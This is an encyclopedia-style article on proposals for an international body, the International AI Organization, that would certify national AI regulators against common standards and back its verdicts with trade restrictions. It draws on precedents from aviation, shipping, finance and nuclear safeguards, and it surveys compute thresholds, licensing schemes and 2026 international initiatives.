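# International certification of national AI regulators

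## What an international body can judge: firms, facilities or regulators

Under international certification of national AI regulators, an international body would examine each state's AI laws, its regulator and that regulator's ability to enforce the laws, and would decide whether they meet an agreed standard. Member states would then restrict trade in AI products and specialised AI chips with any state that fails. National governments would still inspect the companies themselves. No such body exists. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest version of the proposal. It calls the certifier the International AI Organization and the method jurisdictional certification, where a jurisdiction is a state or bloc with its own laws.

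Governments already let outsiders examine how they regulate airlines, ships and banks, and the AI proposal copies those arrangements. These outsiders look at quite different things from a company auditor or a nuclear plant inspector.

### A forest, a reactor and an aviation authority

A timber company can seek certification that its wood is responsibly harvested under the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, a non-governmental organisation. Trager and colleagues report that more than forty certification bodies around the world audit forestry firms against those standards, and that another organisation, Assurance Services International, audits the certification bodies. Certified wood looks the same as other wood, so auditors also follow it along the supply chain and check that only certified companies trade in it. The auditors judge a firm and its product, and no government need take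 part. Certified wood can sell for a higher price, but a firm that does not care about the higher price can stay out.

When a nuclear power plant is inspected, the party under suspicion is usually the government, because nuclear technology that generates electricity can also serve a weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how much nuclear material a facility holds, where it is, and whether the amounts match what the state has declared. The agency calls these measures safeguards. It uses the evidence from the plant to judge whether the state has kept its material out of weapons.

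The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits civil aviation authorities, the government offices that license pilots and airlines and check that aircraft are fit to fly. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the audits cover the legislation, resources and other capacities that governments use to put ICAO's standards into practice. They do not cover airlines, airports or other operators.

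A judgment on a regulator is therefore indirect. A good audit shows travellers that a competent authority is watching the airline, but it doesn't show that the airline is safe. The advantages are that the international body deals with one government per country instead of with every operator, and that companies can keep their technical secrets at home. Secrecy matters a great deal for AI. Trager and colleagues think that an international body with enough access to check the most advanced developers would probably spread the techniques it saw.

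The forestry scheme has the same arrangement on a smaller scale, because Assurance Services International judges the auditors, who then judge the forests. But if an auditor loses its accreditation, a timber company can hire another. An airline can't choose another regulator because it depends on the authority of the country where it is based, so a bad verdict on that authority can hurt a careful airline as much as a careless one. A careful AI developer would face the same problem in a state that failed certification.

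### Four bodies that already judge states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) dates from 1944 and serves 193 countries. It sets minimum standards for international civil aviation, which governments then apply. It began auditing its members in January 1999 because of widespread concern about the adequacy of safety oversight worldwide, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*. ICAO does not ground airlines itself and leaves penalties to other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration independently assesses whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and it can stop airlines from operating in the United States if their country's authority does not. China and the European Union have related rules.

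The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping, created by a 1948 convention (IMO, *Frequently Asked Questions*). It adopts rules that each state must enforce on ships flying its flag. IMO's audits of states began as a voluntary scheme in 2006 and became a treaty obligation in 2016 (IMO, *Member State Audit Scheme*). Under the framework IMO adopted in December 2025, auditors assess whether a state has passed the necessary laws, enforces them, and keeps control of the outside organisations to which it delegates ship surveys (IMO, 2025). In August 2026, IMO announced that it had completed the first mandatory round, which covered 168 member states, or 94 per cent of its members (IMO, 2026).

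IMO has no power to punish either. Inspectors in foreign ports check visiting ships, and port authorities can detain a ship or refuse it entry. IMO's *Port State Control* calls these inspections a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. Inspectors judge the ship itself, whatever the auditors thought of its flag state, so shipping has checks on both regulators and the ships they regulate.

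The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026), and its June meeting adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye. FATF assesses both a country's laws and how effectively the authorities apply them. It publicly lists states with serious weaknesses. FATF's *grey list* (2026) covers countries that have promised to fix "strategic deficiencies" within an agreed time, while a more serious list, informally called the black list, covers high-risk jurisdictions. National authorities pass the lists on to the firms they supervise. For instance, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), a notice from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, advises readers to keep up to date with the grey list, to which FATF had just added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea. How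 much listing harms a country depends on how foreign governments and banks treat it.

The IAEA tracks nuclear material and looks for signs that a state has broken its commitments. When it detects a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to act. Trager and colleagues note that referrals have sometimes led to military action by member states, and that the process is slow and contentious because the great powers want different things. They are unsure whether to count referral as enforcement. The IAEA also guarantees board seats to the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, which gives the countries with the largest nuclear industries a say in how the agency is run.

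All four bodies leave punishment to others. A foreign aviation regulator, a port authority or a bank can act without waiting for a vote, but any of five states can veto action through the Security Council. Trager and colleagues want AI to follow the aviation pattern, with each member state writing the trade restriction into its own law.

### Why AI raises the question

A regulator can usually reach a factory on its own territory and stop a dangerous product at the border. These controls work less well for AI systems, which developers assemble from components made in several countries and offer over the internet to users everywhere. A trained model is a digital file, which a thief can copy exactly and carry off on an ordinary storage device. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, takes enormous computing power. Running it takes far less, so many more people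 can use a stolen or freely published model than could have built it. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), from a company that employed two of Trager's co-authors, adds that someone in one country can misuse a system from another to cause harm in a third.

National decisions about AI already affect users abroad. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a trade-press article from Biometric Update. Users abroad had no say in the directive, and their own regulators could not have lifted it.

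The larger worry is that some states will regulate too little. A developer that spends time and money on safety loses ground to one that does not. A government can therefore help its own firms, or attract foreign ones, by requiring less of them. Other governments then face pressure to relax their rules too, and standards drift towards those of the least demanding state. Trager and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Certification is meant to stop it by letting governments see whether others are upholding the standard, and by making those that are not lose trade.

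They argue that a race to the bottom exists but do not measure it. The closest measurement comes from shipping. IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination* reports that accident rates and port detentions differ very significantly between the flags of states with a substantial, expert maritime administration and those of states without one. IMO attributes the difference to a lack of expertise, experience and resources. That is a failure of regulation but not a race, and a state that fails because it lacks trained surveyors needs help more than a penalty.

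Countries may also have limited scope at present to compete by loosening AI rules. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers build the most capable models mostly in the United States and China. Permissive laws alone cannot give a small state the chips and capital that frontier training requires, though it could more easily host a copy of a finished model. Firms also don't always want weak rules. Companies under strict law at home tend to lobby for equal strictness abroad, which some see as a motive for American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A bad accident anywhere can also turn the public against a whole industry, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. These considerations make such competition less likely among small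 states than between the United States and China, where the commercial and strategic stakes are highest.

One large, strict market might set the rules for everyone and make a certifier unnecessary. The EU's data protection law partly had this effect, because firms that had rebuilt their systems to comply saw no point in keeping a weaker version for other countries. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the same will happen with AI. Christoph, writing in 2026, doubts it because a developer can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers the full documentation and everyone else the minimum, at little extra cost. Iradukunda argued the opposite in 2025 for the most general models, reasoning that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and that a separate model for each market would cost too much. If Iradukunda is right, EU law does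 part of the certifier's work, at least for developers that have signed the code.

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models. Biometric Update reports that 22 leaders signed it. The United States and China did not. The signatories ask for mandatory testing of models before release and for independent evaluators, so developers and their products would be judged. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Whether one country would accept an evaluation carried out in another is still unsettled. Regulators matter here because a government has little reason to rely on a foreign test unless it trusts the authority that oversaw it.

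### The national regimes a certifier would find

Binding law aimed at advanced AI is still sparse in late 2026. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, defined as those trained on large amounts of data and competent at a wide range of tasks, and places a separate tier of obligations on those that carry systemic risk. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states, while the federal process, under an executive order, is voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its duties depend on two categories of harm, "catastrophic risk" and the "critical safety incident", and Schwab and colleagues note that neither has an exact equivalent in EU law. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023.

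These laws differ in what they cover and in what they count as harm, so a common standard would have to be compatible with all of them. A law may also have little effect once passed. Anton Leicht, a critic whose case Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that the EU Act has faltered because it has been repeatedly delayed and its enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

An international body would have less to examine in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. A working paper by Schwab and colleagues maps the rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, as of the end of July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty on developers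 to evaluate their models. Four in five of the responsible authorities had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies tasked with evaluating models had the power to act on their findings.

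## The International AI Organization proposed in 2023, and what followed

When Trager and colleagues published their proposal in 2023, the EU had not yet passed its AI Act and California had no law on frontier models. They assumed that the countries leading in AI would soon regulate it at home, probably by licensing developers and making them liable for harm. Regulators in those countries would then help other governments set up similar agencies by lending experts and sharing technical information that was safe to share. International certification would come last, after national regulators were in place.

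By late 2026 this has happened only in part. The United States has state agencies and a voluntary federal scheme for developers, but no single AI regulator to audit.

### A standard, a certificate and a trade law

Under the proposal, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would set standards and certify states against them, and national trade laws would give the certificates force. National regulators and AI firms would help write the standards, because a few companies hold most of the technical expertise. This gives firms influence over rules that will later bind them, and Trager and colleagues admit that industry capture is a constant worry for standards bodies.

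The standards would cover AI firms and data centres as well as regulators. For example, a state might have to license anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The IAIO would normally judge the regulator that issues those licences, not the firms that hold them.

Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describes two forms the trade restrictions could take. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

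The strong version addresses a common problem with international agreements. Punishing a rule-breaker burdens the government that does it, so each government would rather leave the job to someone else. Once the restrictions are law in every member state, enforcement happens by default, and governments would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this needs more political will at the start. They also think the departure of one or a few key markets could push the remaining members back to the basic version or end the agreement altogether.

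### From joining to a certificate

A country might have a few AI developers, one large data centre and no AI regulator. If its firms want to sell abroad and its data centre runs on imported chips, its government has a reason to join once enough of its trading partners have.

A country seeking certification would begin by passing laws that adopt the IAIO's minimum standards. Trager and colleagues would let the country choose its own legal mechanism as long as the result met the standards. They think governments that disagree about issues such as privacy can still agree on threats to public safety. Under the strong version, the country would also have to restrict its own trade with uncertified states after some lead time, so it might lose some trade before it gained any.

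Next the country needs a working regulator. The IAIO would send experts and look for other governments willing to help. Trager and colleagues point to Kyrgyzstan, which ICAO audited in 2016. Specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. ICAO later announced that the country had resolved a significant safety concern.

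The government would then open its regulatory system to IAIO auditors, who would assess both the law and the capacity to enforce it. They would probably also assess results, as FATF does when it checks whether a country's controls on money laundering achieve eleven defined outcomes. A regulator that exists mainly on paper would probably fail at this stage.

A certificate would let the country's firms sell AI products to members and its data centre apply for advanced chips. The certificate would be required for the chips but would not guarantee them, since governments already consider other factors when deciding which chip exports to allow.

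To keep its certificate, the country would have to keep complying as the standard changed. Trager and colleagues want frequent updates that spread quickly to national regulators. Existing audits of states are much slower. The IMO took ten years to complete its first compulsory round. At that pace, an AI certifier could certify a regulator that was adequate when the auditors visited but badly out of date two years later.

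### Monitoring, chip records and second opinions

A small country that cannot afford a technical agency could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly. The IAIO would examine the companies, and the home government would impose any penalties. The country would save the cost of building an agency and updating it whenever standards changed, and it would not have to guard sensitive company data with weak cybersecurity. Trager and colleagues argue that outside monitoring may also be more credible to other states. They cite Hans Blix, who as head of the IAEA compared its work to that of a company that inspects lifts. People would have less confidence in an inspection notice if the building's owner had done the inspection.

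This service would suit many of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, where most of the responsible authorities have mandates older than general-purpose AI. But it creates a conflict of interest, because the IAIO would certify a state partly on the basis of monitoring by its own staff. Trager and colleagues reduce the conflict by putting certification and firm monitoring in different branches of the organisation, but both branches would answer to the same leadership. They also suggest that certifying such states might cost less, though a cheaper audit could easily be less thorough.

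The IAIO could also keep a registry of specialised AI chips, recording the location and owner of each under a unique identifier, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. Chips are easier to track than algorithms or data because only one party can possess a given chip at a time. Auditors could check a government's claims against the registry. If it listed tens of thousands of chips in a country whose regulator knew of no large data centres, the auditors would know that something was wrong.

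A chip's location does not show what it is being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty technical mechanisms that could help. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their activity. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide better evidence. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

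Leading states could also run their own checks, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does alongside ICAO. They might do so when they have information they are unwilling to share. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. Its home government knows that a licensing rule based on computing power is too lax, but explaining this could reveal the discovery to competitors. The government could recommend a stricter rule to the IAIO without explaining why, though other members would have less reason to accept it. Or it could apply the stricter rule itself when it assesses other countries.

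The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem. After the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq following the Gulf War, it began to consider intelligence from member states, and it let only a few staff who had signed confidentiality agreements see it. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to help but not fully solve the problem. A leading state might go further and insist on scrutinising foreign firms itself before allowing trade with their country. Trager and colleagues warn that this would be controversial and could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

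### Why the proposal covers only civilian AI

Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They regard military AI as dangerous and want governments to work on it in parallel, but arms control is slow, and they do not want it to hold up rules for companies.

They also argue that the most advanced work was happening in companies anyway. They cite estimates that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, while American firms invested about $47 billion. Rules for civilian AI could also influence armies indirectly, because military systems tend to rely on civilian technology and supply chains.

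The exclusion depends on who builds a system, so a model that a company develops for general sale and later licenses to an army seems to count as civilian, while a similar model that a defence ministry commissions for itself does not. A government that disliked the IAIO's standard could therefore move a frontier project under military control, and the country's certificate would not cover it. This mattered less in 2023, when few people expected states to take over frontier development, but it would matter a great deal if governments came to see the best models as strategic assets.

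### A new body without a treaty, in six months

Trager and colleagues claim that states could set up the IAIO without a treaty. A treaty usually gives an international body its powers, but the IAIO would need few, because states would meet its standards in order to trade with states that required them. Trager and colleagues point out that the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes industrial standards, and the body that manages internet domain names both began without treaties. So did the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections. They are unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, partly because the permanent members of the Security Council have differing interests in AI. It could instead be an independent non-profit body or a partnership between governments and private organisations.

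These precedents show that an international body can operate without a treaty, but none of them combines judging governments with a trade penalty. Standards bodies do not certify governments, and a government that runs a bad election does not automatically lose export markets. ICAO and IMO, which the proposal resembles much more closely, both rest on conventions. IMO's history gives the claim some support, since states accepted voluntary audits for ten years before they became mandatory, but those states already belonged to a treaty organisation. Even without a treaty, each member would need the power to restrict trade, and many governments would have to ask their parliaments for it.

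Trager and colleagues also proposed an ambitious timetable. Governments would set milestones at a global summit and agree on the structure of the regime within six months of it. They would first settle which risks the regime covered, how it would write standards and how it would deal with national regulators. The standards could come later. Meanwhile, a smaller group of states could start on its own, which might also put pressure on the others to agree.

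Trager and colleagues took ICAO as their precedent. President Roosevelt invited governments to a conference in September 1944, and 52 of them negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month, signing it on 7 December. Trager and colleagues concede that many negotiations take much longer, particularly when groups of countries want different things. Britain hosted a global summit on AI safety in November 2023, so six months would have run out in May 2024. More than two years after that, the IAIO still does not exist. Separating the structure from the standards probably made the task look easier than it was, because choosing which risks to cover also means choosing whose companies the rules will affect.

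### Rival designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, who also worked on the IAIO proposal, and others, set out a looser design at about the same time. It describes four possible institutions. The closest to the IAIO is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Monitoring is essential to the IAIO proposal, because without it there would be no certificate for the trade laws to refer to. Governments could set up the Advanced AI Governance Organization first and decide about monitoring later, which would make it easier to create but also much easier for governments to ignore.

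A narrower version of certification could apply FATF's method to computing power alone. Banks must check who their customers are, and FATF assesses whether governments make them do it. Cloud companies could have the same duty towards customers who rent large amounts of computing power. A 2023 US executive order required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari considers such checks feasible in the near term. However, a customer whom one provider turns away can divide the work among several others or go to another country. An international assessor could look for countries whose providers don't check their customers. Like the IAIO, it would judge regulators, but only on whether they enforce these checks, and it would miss developers who own their data centres.

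A club of aligned states could agree on standards among themselves instead of forming a global body. Its members would share sensitive information more readily and could start sooner. States outside the club would have less reason to regard the standards as legitimate or to follow them. The two designs can be combined, with a minimum standard for all states and stricter rules for club members.

The IAIO might have to begin as a club. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could found it, commit to restricting trade with uncertified states, and rely on that pressure to bring others in. This is the most realistic route in the proposal, but it changes what certification means. States that join later would face a standard they had no part in writing, and a founder could find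 it hard to prove that a refusal was about safety and not rivalry.

Several other proposals would apply international checks to facilities, chips or training runs. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency similar to the IAEA. Among the later proposals that Ansari reviews, Belfield's combines national rules tied to computing power with an international agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that stop working after a set number of operations, along with licences and registries. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty under which the parties would verify each other's compliance.

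Ansari mainly objects that these plans depend on technology that is not ready. The mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are also the least mature, and a few manufacturers may lose their control over the supply of advanced chips before the technology arrives. Certifying regulators avoids some of this delay, since auditors can already read laws, interview officials and review past cases. But the missing technology would still limit what they could verify. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own computing power, and that none has an independent technical means of checking the figures. The IAIO could therefore confirm that a regulator collects the figures, but not that they are accurate.

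### What governments have taken up

China has gone furthest in creating an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the members. China had first proposed the organization a year earlier, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the call of the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

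WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions neither audits of members' regulators nor trade penalties among them. Members could add audits later, as the IMO did decades after its founding, but for now WAICO looks like a forum for cooperation rather than a certifier.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which drew a different group of countries. Its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission. The two groups overlap slightly, since Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also lists Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India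 did not join, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

The statement's requests to governments are closer to the IAIO proposal than its demands on companies are. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that signatories want countries to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and want every region to have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that would bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes the request to "build on existing international mechanisms", which leaves room for a body modelled on ICAO. But the signatories do not say whether the institution would verify models, companies or governments.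 The statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

The US government has resisted most efforts of this kind. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the government supports cooperation among like-minded nations in its 2025 AI Action Plan, but complains that too many international initiatives have promoted burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies. Two days before the September statement, President Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. On 20 September, American and Chinese officials did discuss a channel for raising concerns about AI, and the US government announced one five days later, Axios reported. Such a channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't require either country to show the other how it regulates AI.

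American companies have asked for more international coordination on AI than their government has. On 21 September OpenAI called for a US-led global coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). It also wanted the United States to lead work on technical standards (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, 2026). Later that week its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that countries need shared standards so that they can compare evidence and verify compliance, according to Jawa Pos' *AS Tolak Usulan OpenAI dan Anthropic, Standar AI Global Terancam Buntu* (2026), an Indonesian report that draws on the BBC. According to its headline, the United States rejected the proposals.

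Altman's request for ways to verify compliance is compatible with certification, and a US-led coalition could be the kind of club that might grow into the IAIO. But the standards he described would apply to AI systems, measuring what models can do, how risky they are and whether their safeguards are adequate. He did not propose that anyone examine the US government's own oversight, which a certifier would have to do before it could ask other countries to accept the same examination.

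France, which had stayed out of the September statement, launched its own initiative on 9 November. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty heads of government, company leaders and researchers in Paris and online. He announced commitments to evaluate the most advanced models independently and publicly, to share alerts after serious incidents and to hold developers accountable, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls safe and widely available AI a common responsibility.

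Seven companies signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised to disclose known risks and to provide ways of shutting models down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gives no timetable and no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks teeth. The commitments concern only models and their makers, so the Paris Call does not include judging regulators either.

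After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did address national regulation, saying that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Trager and colleagues' proposal would allow this if each approach met a common minimum, which the IAIO would check. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a priority of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes all six large AI and economic powers that stayed out of the September statement.

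## The standard a national AI regulator would have to meet

A certifier could let Japan and the EU monitor AI models differently, but it would first have to know what the two approaches must have in common. The standard that Trager and colleagues propose would cover a state's laws, its capacity to enforce them and probably the results. Aviation and finance already have standards that cover all three, so they are the obvious precedents.

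### Laws, powers and results

ICAO divides a state's safety oversight into eight areas, which it calls critical elements. Five cover regulation, including aviation legislation and operating instructions, and the other three cover implementation, including licensing and resolving safety problems.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses a country's laws separately from their results. It rates technical compliance against 40 Recommendations on the laws and powers a country needs, and effectiveness by whether the country's system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes" for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. A country can therefore have all the right laws and still get a poor assessment.

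On paper, according to Schwab and colleagues, a duty to report serious AI incidents needs a body that receives the reports, an event that triggers them, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. If one of these is missing, the duty is unenforceable in practice. They found 27 provisions on incident reporting in their twenty jurisdictions, and only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in EU law, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. A strict certifier could find fault even with the EU, because its separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models carries fines but no fixed deadline, only a requirement to report "without undue delay".

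The regulator also needs staff who can understand a report, access to the developer's records, and the power to order a change or stop the model. Governments have often put the expertise in one body and the power in another. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its own findings. A standard could allow separate agencies, but it should at least require the technical body to pass its findings to an authority that can act on them.

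Results are the hardest layer to define. The IAIO might want to know whether and how quickly companies reported incidents, and whether the regulator made them fix the cause. But a year without reports could mean that companies were careful or that they failed to report incidents. FATF can look at how a country supervises many banks. A national AI regulator might oversee only two or three frontier developers, so one badly handled case could decide its rating. A state with no frontier developer would have no cases, so the IAIO could judge it on how it supervises its data centres or how its officials perform in a simulated emergency.

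### Three licences and a liability law

Trager and colleagues sketch possible laws under which each state would require licences for frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres.

The model licence would apply to any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training computation. Before building such a model, a firm would tell the regulator how it planned to train it, on what data and on which hardware. The firm or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would need the technical means to check that the training took place on the hardware the firm named. It would also control access to the finished model, for example by requiring security measures against theft and forbidden kinds of further training.

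A firm that used more than a certain amount of computation to train a model would itself need a licence. To get one, it would have to show that its systems were secure, that it followed guidance on sharing models, and that it had complied with the rules in the past. A firm with a bad record could therefore lose the right to train any large model, even if its next project looked safe.

Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third licence. Their operators could not supply computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. They would have to account for every chip they bought, protect the models they hosted, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. An operator that broke the rules could lose its licence.

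The data centre licence makes the other two easier to enforce. A developer without a licence would struggle to rent enough chips, so regulators would not have to find every secretive developer themselves. A developer could still split its training between several small data centres, so Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators consider the distance between chips and the speed of their connections. They also think measuring a data centre's total computing speed may be better than counting its chips.

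Alongside the licences, they want laws that make developers liable for harm and penalise those that break the rules on responsible development and release. They argue that existing American liability law is weak, because victims may struggle even to establish a right to sue. In a certification standard, liability would require less technical expertise from the regulator, but it works only after someone has been harmed and can identify who was responsible.

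### Where the compute threshold belongs

Legislators have since set much higher computation thresholds for models than Trager and colleagues did. The thresholds are written as powers of ten, so each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation.

| Source of the rule | Training computation | Effect of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues' sketch (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | The model needs a licence |
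| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, which the developer can dispute |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model |
| South Korea's Enforcement Decree (2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model meets one of three conditions, all of which are necessary |

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need a licence under the 2023 sketch and would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models, but it would fall outside the Korean and Californian definitions. The consequences also differ, since needing permission to build a model is a much heavier burden than having to assess and test it.

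Trager and colleagues expected the computation threshold to change, partly because algorithms become more efficient. Developers can then reach the same capabilities with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Bigger budgets are a reason to raise it, because otherwise the licence would soon cover many models that are far from the frontier. Legislators have so far raised it. Korea also requires a model to be state of the art and to pose a sufficiently severe risk, so its regulator can't rely on the threshold alone.

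The choice of threshold determines how many regulators would have models to license. Schwab and colleagues defined a frontier developer using California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the outside estimates of training computation they relied on, no developer based in the twenty jurisdictions reaches that level, not even Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. An international standard set there would apply mainly to American and Chinese developers, and most other states would only have to show that they were ready to regulate such a model if one appeared. A standard set at 10²⁴ FLOP would give many more countries something to license, but many of those models would probably pose little danger.

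The thresholds for models and data centres also need to move together. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a reasonable figure for the best chips of 2023, a data centre with 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, so the two thresholds in the sketch fit well. Reaching 10²⁵ would take more than nine months, and reaching 10²⁶ would take nearly eight years. If a standard raised only the model threshold, to 10²⁶, regulators would be licensing many data centres that could not realistically train a covered model on their own.

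### Identical rules or equal effect

The simplest standard would require every state to adopt the same rules. An auditor could compare the texts, and a state that failed would find it hard to claim bias. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives two reasons why national regimes might converge. Multinational developers want to meet one set of requirements, and states want to know that others are not undercutting them. The developers' interest favours identical rules, but the concern about undercutting, which matters most for certification, requires only equally strict ones.

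If the IAIO turned the 2023 sketch into a checklist of identical rules, the EU would fail because it does not require a licence to train a general-purpose model. Yet the EU has the most extensive binding law on such models among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Trager and colleagues avoid this result by leaving the legal mechanism to each government. The certifier would then have to decide whether different rules have equal effect, a question that also arises in trade disputes.

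The EU would have a good case for certification on its laws and powers, but it might not satisfy the International AI Organization (IAIO) on verification. Developers of models with systemic risk must test those models for vulnerabilities, and the EU's AI Office can investigate developers and fine them. The law lets developers do the testing themselves, though, and the AI Office relies on their own figures for computing power. The more detailed safety measures are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it, and there is no official technical standard for these models yet.

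A voluntary regime would be much harder to judge. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. It has no statutory mandate and cannot make a company change a model. If every leading company submitted its models and fixed the problems the institute found, the effect could be similar to a law's. But that would depend on the companies continuing to cooperate, and a certificate is supposed to reassure other states even when companies stop cooperating.

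Some voluntary rules have more force than their legal texts alone would suggest. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance as an order. The AI guidance from the United Arab Emirates' central bank is formally not law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Canada's voluntary code has little force, according to an expert there, because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

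Accepting different national rules that have equal effect is fairer, but it gives the certifier more discretion. The certifier might believe an ally's account of its informal influence over companies and doubt a rival's. It could limit this risk by accepting voluntary testing in ordinary cases but requiring every state to have a legal power to intervene when a company refuses to cooperate. Japan and Britain could keep much of their present approach under such a rule, though they might need new legislation to give them that power.

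### Two attempts to grade national regimes

Two studies published in 2026 show what grading would involve. One, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), covers 24 countries, including the United States and China. Its writing group came from Chinese institutions, and one of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal.

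The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it had a channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to rate the country on 22 indicators, each with five tiers from S (highest) to D. For laws and policies, a national strategy and a set of ethical principles earn Tier C, and dedicated AI legislation or rules earn Tier B. Tier A also requires regulatory action over a particular AI product. Tier S requires a fuller set of measures, including a cross-sectoral AI law and a penalty, ban or similar decision. The difference between Tiers B and A resembles FATF's distinction between having a law and using it.

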